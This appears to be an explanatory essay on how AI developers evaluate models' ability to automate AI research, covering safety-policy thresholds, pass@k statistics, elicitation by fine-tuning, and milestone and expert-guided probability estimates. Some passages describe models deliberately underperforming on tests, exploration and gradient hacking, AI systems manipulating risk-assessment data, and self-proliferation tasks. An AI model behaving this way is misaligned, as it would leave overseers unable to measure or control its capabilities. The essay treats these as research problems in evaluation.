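# Evaluating AI systems' ability to do AI research, and why measured gains may understate risk

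## What these evaluations try to find out

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from writing training code to choosing research directions. AI companies now hand part of this work to AI systems. Evaluations of AI R&D ability test how much of the work those systems can do, especially without human help. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on their own models, as do some outside organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously.

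The results feed into developers' written safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the idea dates from 2023, and twelve developers had published such a policy by the time METR compared them. The policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment.

### Why automated AI research counts as a risk

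The main worry is that people will have too little time to test each new model, look for dangerous abilities and secure it against theft and misuse. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, the next model arrives sooner and may be better still at improving its successor. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify and mitigate them, and it counts losing human control of the system among those risks. Its example of a dangerous speed-up is a new model generation in four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, which implies an earlier pace of about twenty weeks. A safety team that needs three weeks to test a model and fix what it finds would then have one week left before the next generation, instead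 of about seventeen.

Anthropic gave prospective investors a similar warning in its share-offering documents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company wrote that AI-assisted research could make model development move faster than the company can develop, test and put in place safety measures. It also conceded that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

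Theft is also a concern, because someone who stole a model that is good at AI research could use it to build stronger ones. Automation could also make risk assessments less reliable. Anthropic expects that highly automated companies may rely on AI systems for much of the analysis behind these assessments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it asks for very high standards of proof at that point, because the systems being studied might have manipulated the data.

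Faster AI research is not harmful in itself. The same agents can do safety work, and if testing and security sped up as much as everything else, the problem would be much smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong. As one such choice, he announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to in the near future.

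### How an agent's run comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After the code "import numpy as", a model might give "np" a probability of 0.98 and spread the remaining 0.02 over thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the text before it.

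An agent is a model that acts in a computer environment over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter. The software that lets the model do this is called the scaffold, and it supplies the tools, memory and instructions. A run starts when the scaffold passes the task description to the model. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text so far, and the model continues from there. The full sequence of actions and responses in one attempt is called a trajectory.

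Because each token is sampled randomly, two attempts from the same starting point can diverge early. In one, the agent may spend an hour repairing a data pipeline, while in the other it may notice that the pipeline is fine and the learning rate is wrong. Evaluators therefore usually run the agent several times on each task and report an average or a success rate.

Reinforcement learning uses the same procedure for training. The agent makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring runs more probable and those in low-scoring runs less probable. Most tests of AI R&D ability resemble this process, except that the model's parameters stay the same after scoring.

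Evaluators can also examine a model's probabilities directly, without having it act. The standard measure is perplexity, which summarises how well a model predicts existing text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it faced eight equally likely tokens at each step, so lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide capability thresholds and called it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Experiments would be needed to establish how closely text prediction tracks the ability to do research.

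### Four things a test might measure

"Good at AI research" can mean at least four different things.

- Skill at a single research task: an evaluator hands an agent a slow training script and measures how much faster the agent can make it run.
- Ability to run a whole project alone: an agent receives an open question and a computing budget, and has to return a finding that specialists accept.
- Usefulness to human researchers: OpenAI says its agents now do three days of work for every day its researchers do, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports.
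- The change in the speed of AI progress: METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

One of these can be high while another is low. An agent that is excellent at speeding up code may have no sense of which experiments are worth running, so a high score on the coding task can overstate its ability as a researcher. OpenAI's figure has a similar weakness because it counts work done, and some of that may be work nobody would have paid a person to do. Even when researchers do gain, progress may not speed up by as much, because experiments are also limited by the supply of chips. Anthropic itself notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace.

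An agent that fails every solo project could still speed up a company a great deal if people step in where it gets stuck. A test that forbids human help would not measure this speedup, so a low autonomy score is weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up progress.

### The thresholds in three developers' policies

OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Version 2 has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they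 had in 2024. At that level OpenAI requires stronger security controls.

OpenAI defines "Critical" as fully automated AI R&D, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI commits to halting further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

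As evidence, OpenAI calls for capability evaluations that "measure the full extent of model capabilities". An internal group of company leaders advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never spells out what would make a research-scientist agent superhuman. It adds that, according to the published safety documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested for biological and cyber risks but none tested for self-improvement. The complaint about definitions seems right, at least for the leading indicator, though the lagging indicator is much more concrete.

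Anthropic's threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy (effective July 8, 2026), has two routes as well. A model crosses it if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions.
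- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing power in a baseline year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the gain for a year at double the rate is 81, not 18. Anthropic's earlier wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic revised it in version 3.1 because a reader could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a weaker condition.

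Anthropic relies for evidence on Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. These contain the results of evaluations by its own staff and, where appropriate, by outsiders, along with anything else the company considered. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The words "or expect" let the company act on a forecast. It did so in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models", in a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

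Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company recommends stricter security for the automation level.

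Its main evidence comes from "early warning evaluations", in which it tries to give the model suitable scaffolding and enough computing power to show what later systems built on it could do. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, to allow for progress between assessments.

The three companies thus look for similar things but set different thresholds. If AI tripled the pace of progress at a company for a year, that would meet Anthropic's test of acceleration but fall short of OpenAI's lagging indicator, and Google DeepMind would have to judge whether it was "substantial". Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's automation tests also take cost into account, so an agent that could replace a research team at fifty times the price would not meet them. None of these definitions includes a benchmark score, so someone always has to argue from test results whether a threshold has been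 reached.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually needs to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if its assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, because the model should then lack the capabilities that a severe risk scenario requires. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

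Showing that a model can do a task is comparatively simple. An agent has to complete the task, and the evaluator has to rule out cheating and a memorised answer. This doesn't establish how well the model would do on other tasks. Speeding up one training script is much less than replacing a research department, and a claim of full automation would need successes across the full range of the department's work, including the parts that are hard to score.

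Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been poor, the scaffold may have lacked a tool, the agent may have run out of time, or the model may have held back. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and a claim that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. The claim has to hold for every way someone might realistically try to use the model, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

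Chance adds to the difficulty. If an agent fails a task in all of 20 independent attempts, the evaluator can only conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that its true success rate is below about 14%. An agent with a 14% success rate would still fail all 20 attempts about one time in twenty. After 300 straight failures, the limit falls to about 1%. Both limits apply only to the prompt, tools and budget that the evaluator used.

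Google DeepMind argues that AI R&D may be easier to evaluate than other areas. With weapons or hacking, outsiders may work much harder to extract a capability than the company did when it tested for it. With AI R&D, the company does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it treats its own experience of speeding up research with AI as evidence, in addition to formal tests. This seems reasonable up to a point. If a company's best researchers use a model every day, with the best tools they can build, and progress does not speed up, that is better evidence that the model's ability is limited than a benchmark failure.

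Such evidence arrives late. Nobody has experience with a model that finished training last week, and a speed-up can be measured only after people have put a model to work. This problem is acute for OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold speed-up to last for several months. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI's own example, about three new generations of models could appear in three months.

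## Scoring what the agent achieves

A newly trained model has no record of use, so evaluators usually start by giving it research tasks and grading the results. These grades are outcome scores, which depend on what the agent produces, not how it produces it.

Evaluators can obtain a score in two ways. They can sample runs from the finished model and grade them without changing its parameters, which measures how often the model succeeds as it stands. They can also train the model on the task first, using reinforcement learning with the grade as the reward, and then grade the trained version. They do this to try to find out how well the model could do if somebody set out to make it good at the task.

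### Success rates and repeated attempts

If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, its estimated success rate is c/n. Many uses of AI allow more than one attempt, though. Someone who wants faster training code can run an agent a hundred times overnight and keep the one version that works. Evaluators therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

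pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting c/n in its place gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimator without this bias. It requires at least k attempts:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds twice in 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Treating c/n as the true success rate would instead give 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or 49%.

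A model can score much higher when it gets many attempts at each problem instead of one. The biggest version of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and over 70% with 100. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so its chances must have varied widely from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues give three examples, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The best temperature (higher values make the sampled text more varied) also depended on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. An evaluator who tunes an agent for one attempt may therefore underestimate what it can do with many.

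If an agent fails all ten of its runs, its estimated success rate is zero, and so is its estimated pass@k for every k up to 10. There is no estimate for larger k. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 26%, from solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, compared with about 14% after 20 failures. An agent with a true success rate of 1% would fail all ten runs about 90% of the time, but in 100 tries it would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). That may be enough in AI research, since a company needs to find a better training algorithm only once.

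These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition, as well as the need for many attempts relative to k. Attempts are not independent if agents share notes, or if a faulty tool makes every attempt crash at the same point. In the second case, an evaluator learns little more from a hundred failures than from one.

### Partial credit and best-of-k

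A pass-or-fail grade gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure, which matters most for long tasks. When Chen and colleagues chained simple text operations, each extra operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five extra steps would make success about a hundred times less likely. An agent could handle most stages of a research task competently and still fail all ten of its runs.

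Partial credit gives points for what the agent completes, for example one point for each working stage. This separates an agent that fails at the last stage from one that cannot load the data. It also makes a score of zero more informative, because an agent that earns no points probably isn't close to succeeding.

An agent can earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution. If half of the tests for a yes-or-no problem have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" passes half of them. The APPS paper, which introduced another set of programming problems, reported both the share of tests passed and the share of fully correct programs. Chen and colleagues used only the stricter second measure, noting that the first was included to reduce noise when almost no programs were fully correct. For research tasks it seems best to report both, since a rising partial score can be an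 early sign of progress but doesn't show that the agent can finish the task.

In best-of-k scoring, the evaluator keeps the highest score from k attempts. On a pass-or-fail task this is pass@k, so a score of zero becomes more informative as k grows. On a task with a continuous score, such as the running time of a program, the best result tends to improve with k even though the model stays the same. Some of that improvement may be measurement noise, so the evaluator should run the winning program again.

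Best-of-k scores also depend on being able to recognise the best attempt. Using unit tests to select from 100 samples, a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token instead reduced this to 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt. Best-of-k scores are therefore more convincing for speeding up code, where attempts can be timed and compared, than for choosing research directions.

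### Training the model before testing it

More attempts do not help if the model is holding back. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that each kind of evaluation can be trusted only under a particular assumption. Evaluators who only sample runs have to assume that the model isn't deliberately doing badly. A model that recognises a test and aims to look weak can give poor answers, and nothing in the procedure penalises it.

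Fine-tuning the model on the task makes this harder, because the training algorithm changes the parameters in whatever direction improves performance. Hubinger distinguished two versions. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good work, and the evaluator then tests it on new tasks of the same kind. To keep performing poorly, the model would have to influence how training changes its parameters. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking and expects it to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability, except in special cases, such as when a model can edit its own parameters.

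Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples as long as its results can be graded, which makes it attractive for tasks that evaluators can judge but cannot do themselves. However, the model learns only from its own attempts, so training cannot reinforce an approach that would work if the model never tries it. Hubinger calls it "exploration hacking" when a model deliberately avoids such an approach.

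He suggested addressing this by mixing in some human demonstrations, so that the model sometimes produces successful work that training can build on. Even weak demonstrations could help, provided the model cannot tell which tasks people are able to demonstrate, but it might well be able to tell when the research is beyond what people can do.

Hubinger thus considered supervised fine-tuning the most reliable method for measuring ability and plain sampling the least. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that fine-tuning can fall short even when the model isn't scheming. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and they teach the model to work like a person, which may not suit it. In RE-Bench, a set of AI R&D tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as humans did. Reinforcement learning can discover such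 habits, but there may be too many possible strategies to search. If the model is deliberately avoiding some strategies, Redwood Research suggests that a person could propose one and check whether the model carries it out.

These seem like the more pressing objections for AI R&D. Demonstrating a three-week research project takes someone three weeks, and an evaluator would need many such demonstrations.

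### The Qbert bug

A commenter on Hubinger's argument raised a case in which learning from reward would reveal more than learning from people. In that case, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained small neural networks to play Atari games using an evolution strategy. Like reinforcement learning, this method needs only a score. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play the game, and averaged the 50 best to produce the starting point for the next round.

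In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. One of the evolved networks finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. The network had found a bug in the game, and the researchers could not explain why it worked.

A model trained on recordings of skilled human players would probably never have found this. It might also have failed to reach a high score the way humans do, because that takes several difficult skills. Hubinger agreed with the commenter. He saw "can the model find a way to do this?" and "can the model do what people do here?" as separate questions, and thought which one matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. He thought the second question would often be more useful for finding out whether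 a model could take over complex human work.

For AI R&D, both questions matter. If an agent halves the cost of training a model with a trick no engineer would have considered, the saving is real and the next model arrives sooner. But a trick that exploits a flaw in one test is useless outside it, just as the Qbert bug is useless in any other game. An outcome score counts both kinds of trick, so a high score can overstate research ability, and somebody has to check how the agent got it to find out whether it does.

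In the same experiment, an evaluator could easily have missed the bug. The network exploited it in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed slightly in their starting conditions. At that rate, someone who watched three games would have had about a 39% chance of not seeing it. Finding the bug also took luck and long training. The best of three training runs averaged about 263,000 points, which is what eight games near a million would produce, while the others averaged about 17,000 and 5,000. After a fifth of the training time, no run had averaged more than 8,000.

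Training did not always lead to good play either. In most training runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored far better than random play, and the algorithm rarely found a better strategy.

### Whether training finds the ceiling

Reinforcement learning on a task often leaves a model scoring below the best that anyone could get from it, so evaluators can't assume that its final score is a ceiling. One reason is the arithmetic of a common training method, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, one success in eight attempts gives an average of 1/8. The successful attempt gets a value of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8, so training makes the successful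 actions more probable. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the parameters do not change.

A model with a 1% success rate produces at least one success in about 8% of such groups, so it can learn, though slowly. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard. This kind of exploration failure requires no scheming, but the score alone cannot distinguish it from exploration hacking.

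The problem is common even in mathematics, where grading is easy. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a large training set, and it solved fewer than half of them even once. Rewarding more varied output did not help much with the hardest problems. Showing the model the opening of a correct solution during training and letting it continue from there helped it solve about 10% more of the hard problems, even without these hints. An evaluator using the standard method would have concluded that those problems were beyond the model.

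Whether other remedies work depends heavily on the details. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find the path to a given endpoint in a network with ten branches, each ten steps long. Four training methods all ended with a success rate of zero, although three of them include features meant to help when rewards are rare. When the researchers mixed in easier networks with five branches of five steps, the model learned to solve the original task under the simplest of the four methods. Networks with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop.

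Qu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model made less progress on hard mathematics problems when easier ones were added to its training. The model kept improving on problems it could already solve. The two results are compatible because the five-branch networks require the same search procedure as the ten-branch ones, whereas an easy mathematics problem may have little in common with a hard one. This is a problem for evaluators because a score of zero after training may reflect a poor choice of practice tasks, and nobody knows in advance which practice tasks lead up to original research.

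Training can also lower a model's ceiling while raising its average. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 has fallen from over 99% to 50%. A similar effect occurs in practice. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained models score lower than the original model on pass@k when k is large, such as 512. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) cites findings that training can exclude correct answers the model could previously reach. There is some dispute about how general the effect is, and Qu and colleagues cite work in which careful training reduced it. An evaluator estimating a model's ceiling should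 therefore measure pass@k on the original model as well.

OpenAI used this kind of training to assess what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, a model it was about to release for anyone to download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

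In biology, scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges improved only slightly, within the margin of error. They estimated that reaching a pass@k of 75% on the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. On simulated networks, where an attack requires many connected steps, every model they tested scored 0% without hints.

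The small gain in cybersecurity has two plausible explanations. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so further training may have had little to add, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues also concede that they may have fallen short of the model's best possible performance, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. The result makes it less likely that a quick round of training would have turned the model into a capable attacker, but it cannot establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

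The team left out self-improvement, the category in OpenAI's framework that covers AI R&D. They judged that the model was not close to the "High" threshold and that more fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant skills much. They may well have been right about gpt-oss, but they didn't test this judgement, and it would be harder to defend for a model closer to the threshold.

A high score after training also needs careful interpretation, because the training may have taught the model something it could not do before. The score is relevant to the risk of theft, since a thief could train the model further, but it overstates the risk from an ordinary customer who cannot change the parameters.

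### When one attempt takes days

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, and attempts at research tasks are slow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses simpler reasoning tasks for comparison, where an attempt typically takes 100 to 1,000 tokens and one or two tool calls. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes training on tasks that last hours, with hundreds of steps and around a million tokens per attempt. Because the algorithm compares the attempts in a group, one slow attempt can delay all the others.

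For tasks that can take more than 12 hours, *KLong* (2026) calls training on complete attempts "infeasible". It instead cuts attempts off at a time limit, has another model judge the unfinished work, and raises the limit in stages. This makes training possible but brings back the weakness of partial credit, since work that looks promising after two hours may lead nowhere.

The time an experiment takes also affects what the agent learns. Standard reinforcement learning treats every action as equally long, so reading a file counts the same as training a model for six hours. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) accounts for the time each action takes, which trains the agent to maximise reward per hour. This is sensible for everyday engineering, but it could be misleading in an evaluation of maximum ability, because the agent may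 learn to avoid a slow experiment that would have produced the best result.

If a research task takes an agent two days, and training needs 100 parameter updates that each use eight attempts at each of 16 such tasks, the total is 12,800 attempts, or about 70 years of agent time. Even if all the attempts for one update run in parallel, 100 updates in sequence take 200 days, so the evaluation would take longer than the roughly twenty weeks that separated model generations in OpenAI's 2024 baseline. Collecting attempts continuously, without waiting for each update, would shorten this, but the model would then learn partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

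## Scoring the probability of a successful course of action

Examining a model's probabilities takes much less time and compute than having it act. The evaluator runs the model once over the record of a completed research task and combines the probabilities it assigned to the recorded actions. The model can process the record of a three-week project in minutes. The method also produces a measurement for tasks on which every attempt fails, where an outcome score would be zero.

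### Trajectory log-probability

Suppose the record contains T actions, a₁ to a_T. The history h_t is everything the agent would have had in its context before action t, including the task description, its earlier actions and the computer's responses. The trajectory log-probability is

log p(a₁ | h₁) + log p(a₂ | h₂) + … + log p(a_T | h_T)

Each action is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The total includes only the actions. The computer's responses, such as error messages, are part of the history that later actions are conditioned on.

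If the logarithms are to base 2 and the sign is reversed, the total is in bits. For example, three actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 contribute 1, 3 and 2 bits, so a record of all three totals 6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/64.

The number of bits measures how much outside guidance it would take to steer the model along the recorded route. If a model is equally likely to take any of eight actions and only one works, someone who knows which one can identify it by answering three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the options. A six-bit record takes about six such answers. Doubling the route's probability always reduces the number of bits by one, whether the probability rises from 40% to 80% or from 0.001% to 0.002%.

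Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token, so it comes from the same sum. Because it uses an average, it does not measure how likely the model is to complete the whole task.

### One route among many

An agent can usually succeed in more than one way. Its success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all successful trajectories. The probability of a single reference trajectory is only one term of that sum, so it is a lower bound on the success rate.

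Suppose there are ten successful routes and the agent takes each 0.2% of the time. Its success rate is 2%, or about 5.6 bits. An evaluator who has a record of only one route calculates 0.2%, or about 9.0 bits. This estimate is ten times too low, a difference of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Real tasks have far more than ten routes, because every change to a variable name or comment creates a new trajectory. Suppose a model predicts a 2,000-token reference script with a perplexity of 1.1, which is very good. That is about 0.14 bits per token, or 275 bits in total, so the script has a probability of 2⁻²⁷⁵. The model might still write a working script every time, but it would almost never write this exact one. An evaluator can raise the bound by adding up the probabilities of several reference trajectories, but no practical number of them would cover all the variations.

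The probability of one successful trajectory is only a lower bound on the model's success rate, so this measure is mostly informative when it is high. If one trajectory has a probability of 0.2%, a thousand independent attempts have at least about an 86% chance of producing a success. A probability of 2⁻²⁷⁵ is compatible with nearly any success rate, because the model may succeed in other ways. This is a serious weakness when a developer has to show that a model lacks an ability, which requires an upper bound on its success rate.

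The lower bound holds only if the agent uses the same sampling settings as the calculation and the environment responds as it did in the record. If the recorded experiment works with only half of random seeds, the evaluator has to halve the probability.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, used the probability of a human-written solution only as a last resort. They first ran the agent on the whole task. If it never succeeded, they estimated its success rate from milestones, and they brought in a human expert for milestones it never passed.

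The milestone method has four steps:

1. The evaluator splits the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a starting point at which the earlier ones are already complete. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions for the earlier work.
3. The agent makes several attempts at each milestone from its starting point. Phuong and colleagues used ten.
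4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates together.

For a task with n milestones, the estimate is

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_n | M_{n−1})

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones one time in 20, it completes the task one time in 400. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and about 95 of the runs end at the first milestone, so they don't test the second. An evaluator who instead tests each milestone separately 100 times can expect about five successes at each. This takes a similar amount of compute, because each attempt covers only part of the task.

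When an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, multiplying the observed milestone success rates gives zero. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian calculation. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each milestone, updates on the results, and gives an upper bound that the overall success rate has a 97.5% probability of falling below. On their four-milestone task "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone, and the resulting bound was below 1 in 2,700.

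That bound applies to one complete attempt, but a company could let an agent try repeatedly. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what the same forty failures imply for a longer campaign. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make 185 attempts at individual milestones before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps the milestones it has already passed, the limit is 10. The second case seems closer to research, since an agent whose experiment fails normally still has its code and data.

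Both limits assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone from a state it reached itself than from the prepared one, and that there is no other route to the goal. The record of failures cannot confirm either assumption.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that multiplying the rates can also give a wrong estimate when success at different milestones has a common cause. Suppose an agent comes up with a workable plan in one run out of ten and then passes both milestones, but fails both in the other nine runs. Its true success rate is 10%. If it starts afresh at each milestone, it passes each one 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 1%.

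### Letting an expert choose

The expert method, which Phuong and colleagues call expert best-of-N, doesn't require milestones. It works as follows:

1. Whenever the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible completions from the model and removes duplicates.
2. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each, with the most probable first.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first completion that seems likely to make progress.
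4. The agent continues from there. Picking the completion in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The scoring formula comes from giving position i a fixed probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. The corresponding scores are 1, 2.6 and 3.6 bits. If the expert picks positions 1, 3 and 1 in a three-step task, the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, or about 5.6 bits.

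Every completion on the list comes from the model, so the method does not penalise a model for failing to imitate a person. However, the model's probabilities affect only the order of the list. The first completion counts as one bit whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 2%.

Google used both methods in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on a family of openly downloadable models. The tasks came from Phuong and colleagues and tested self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. Three models failed all ten tasks, so their outcome scores were identical. Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 16 of the 45 milestones and needed 13,026 bits of expert help, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 and needed 11,046 bits, and Gemma 2 27B passed 22 and needed 12,462 bits.

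The two measures rank the models in the same order, which suggests that they detect real differences between agents that all score zero. But the totals are hard to believe as probabilities. The gap of 1,980 bits between the two Gemini models would make the newer one 2¹⁹⁸⁰ times as likely to complete all the tasks.

### How accurate the two methods are

An evaluator can check these methods on easier tasks, where the true success rate is measurable. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, did this with ten tasks involving logic, mathematics, short programs and the command line. They chose highly sequential tasks, which should suit the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four.

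The team ran each task 100 times from start to finish to measure the success rate. They then collected 100 attempts per milestone but, unlike Phuong and colleagues, started each attempt from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. For the expert method, they did three runs per task, with 16 completions at every step.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run counted only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Under the other, only the final answer mattered. These are the results for six of the tasks:

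| Task | Right final answer | Right at every milestone | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Solve puzzles in a chain of files | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Write three scripts on the Collatz conjecture | 76% | 72% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 48% | 38% | 32% | 1.7% |
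| Modify a script twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

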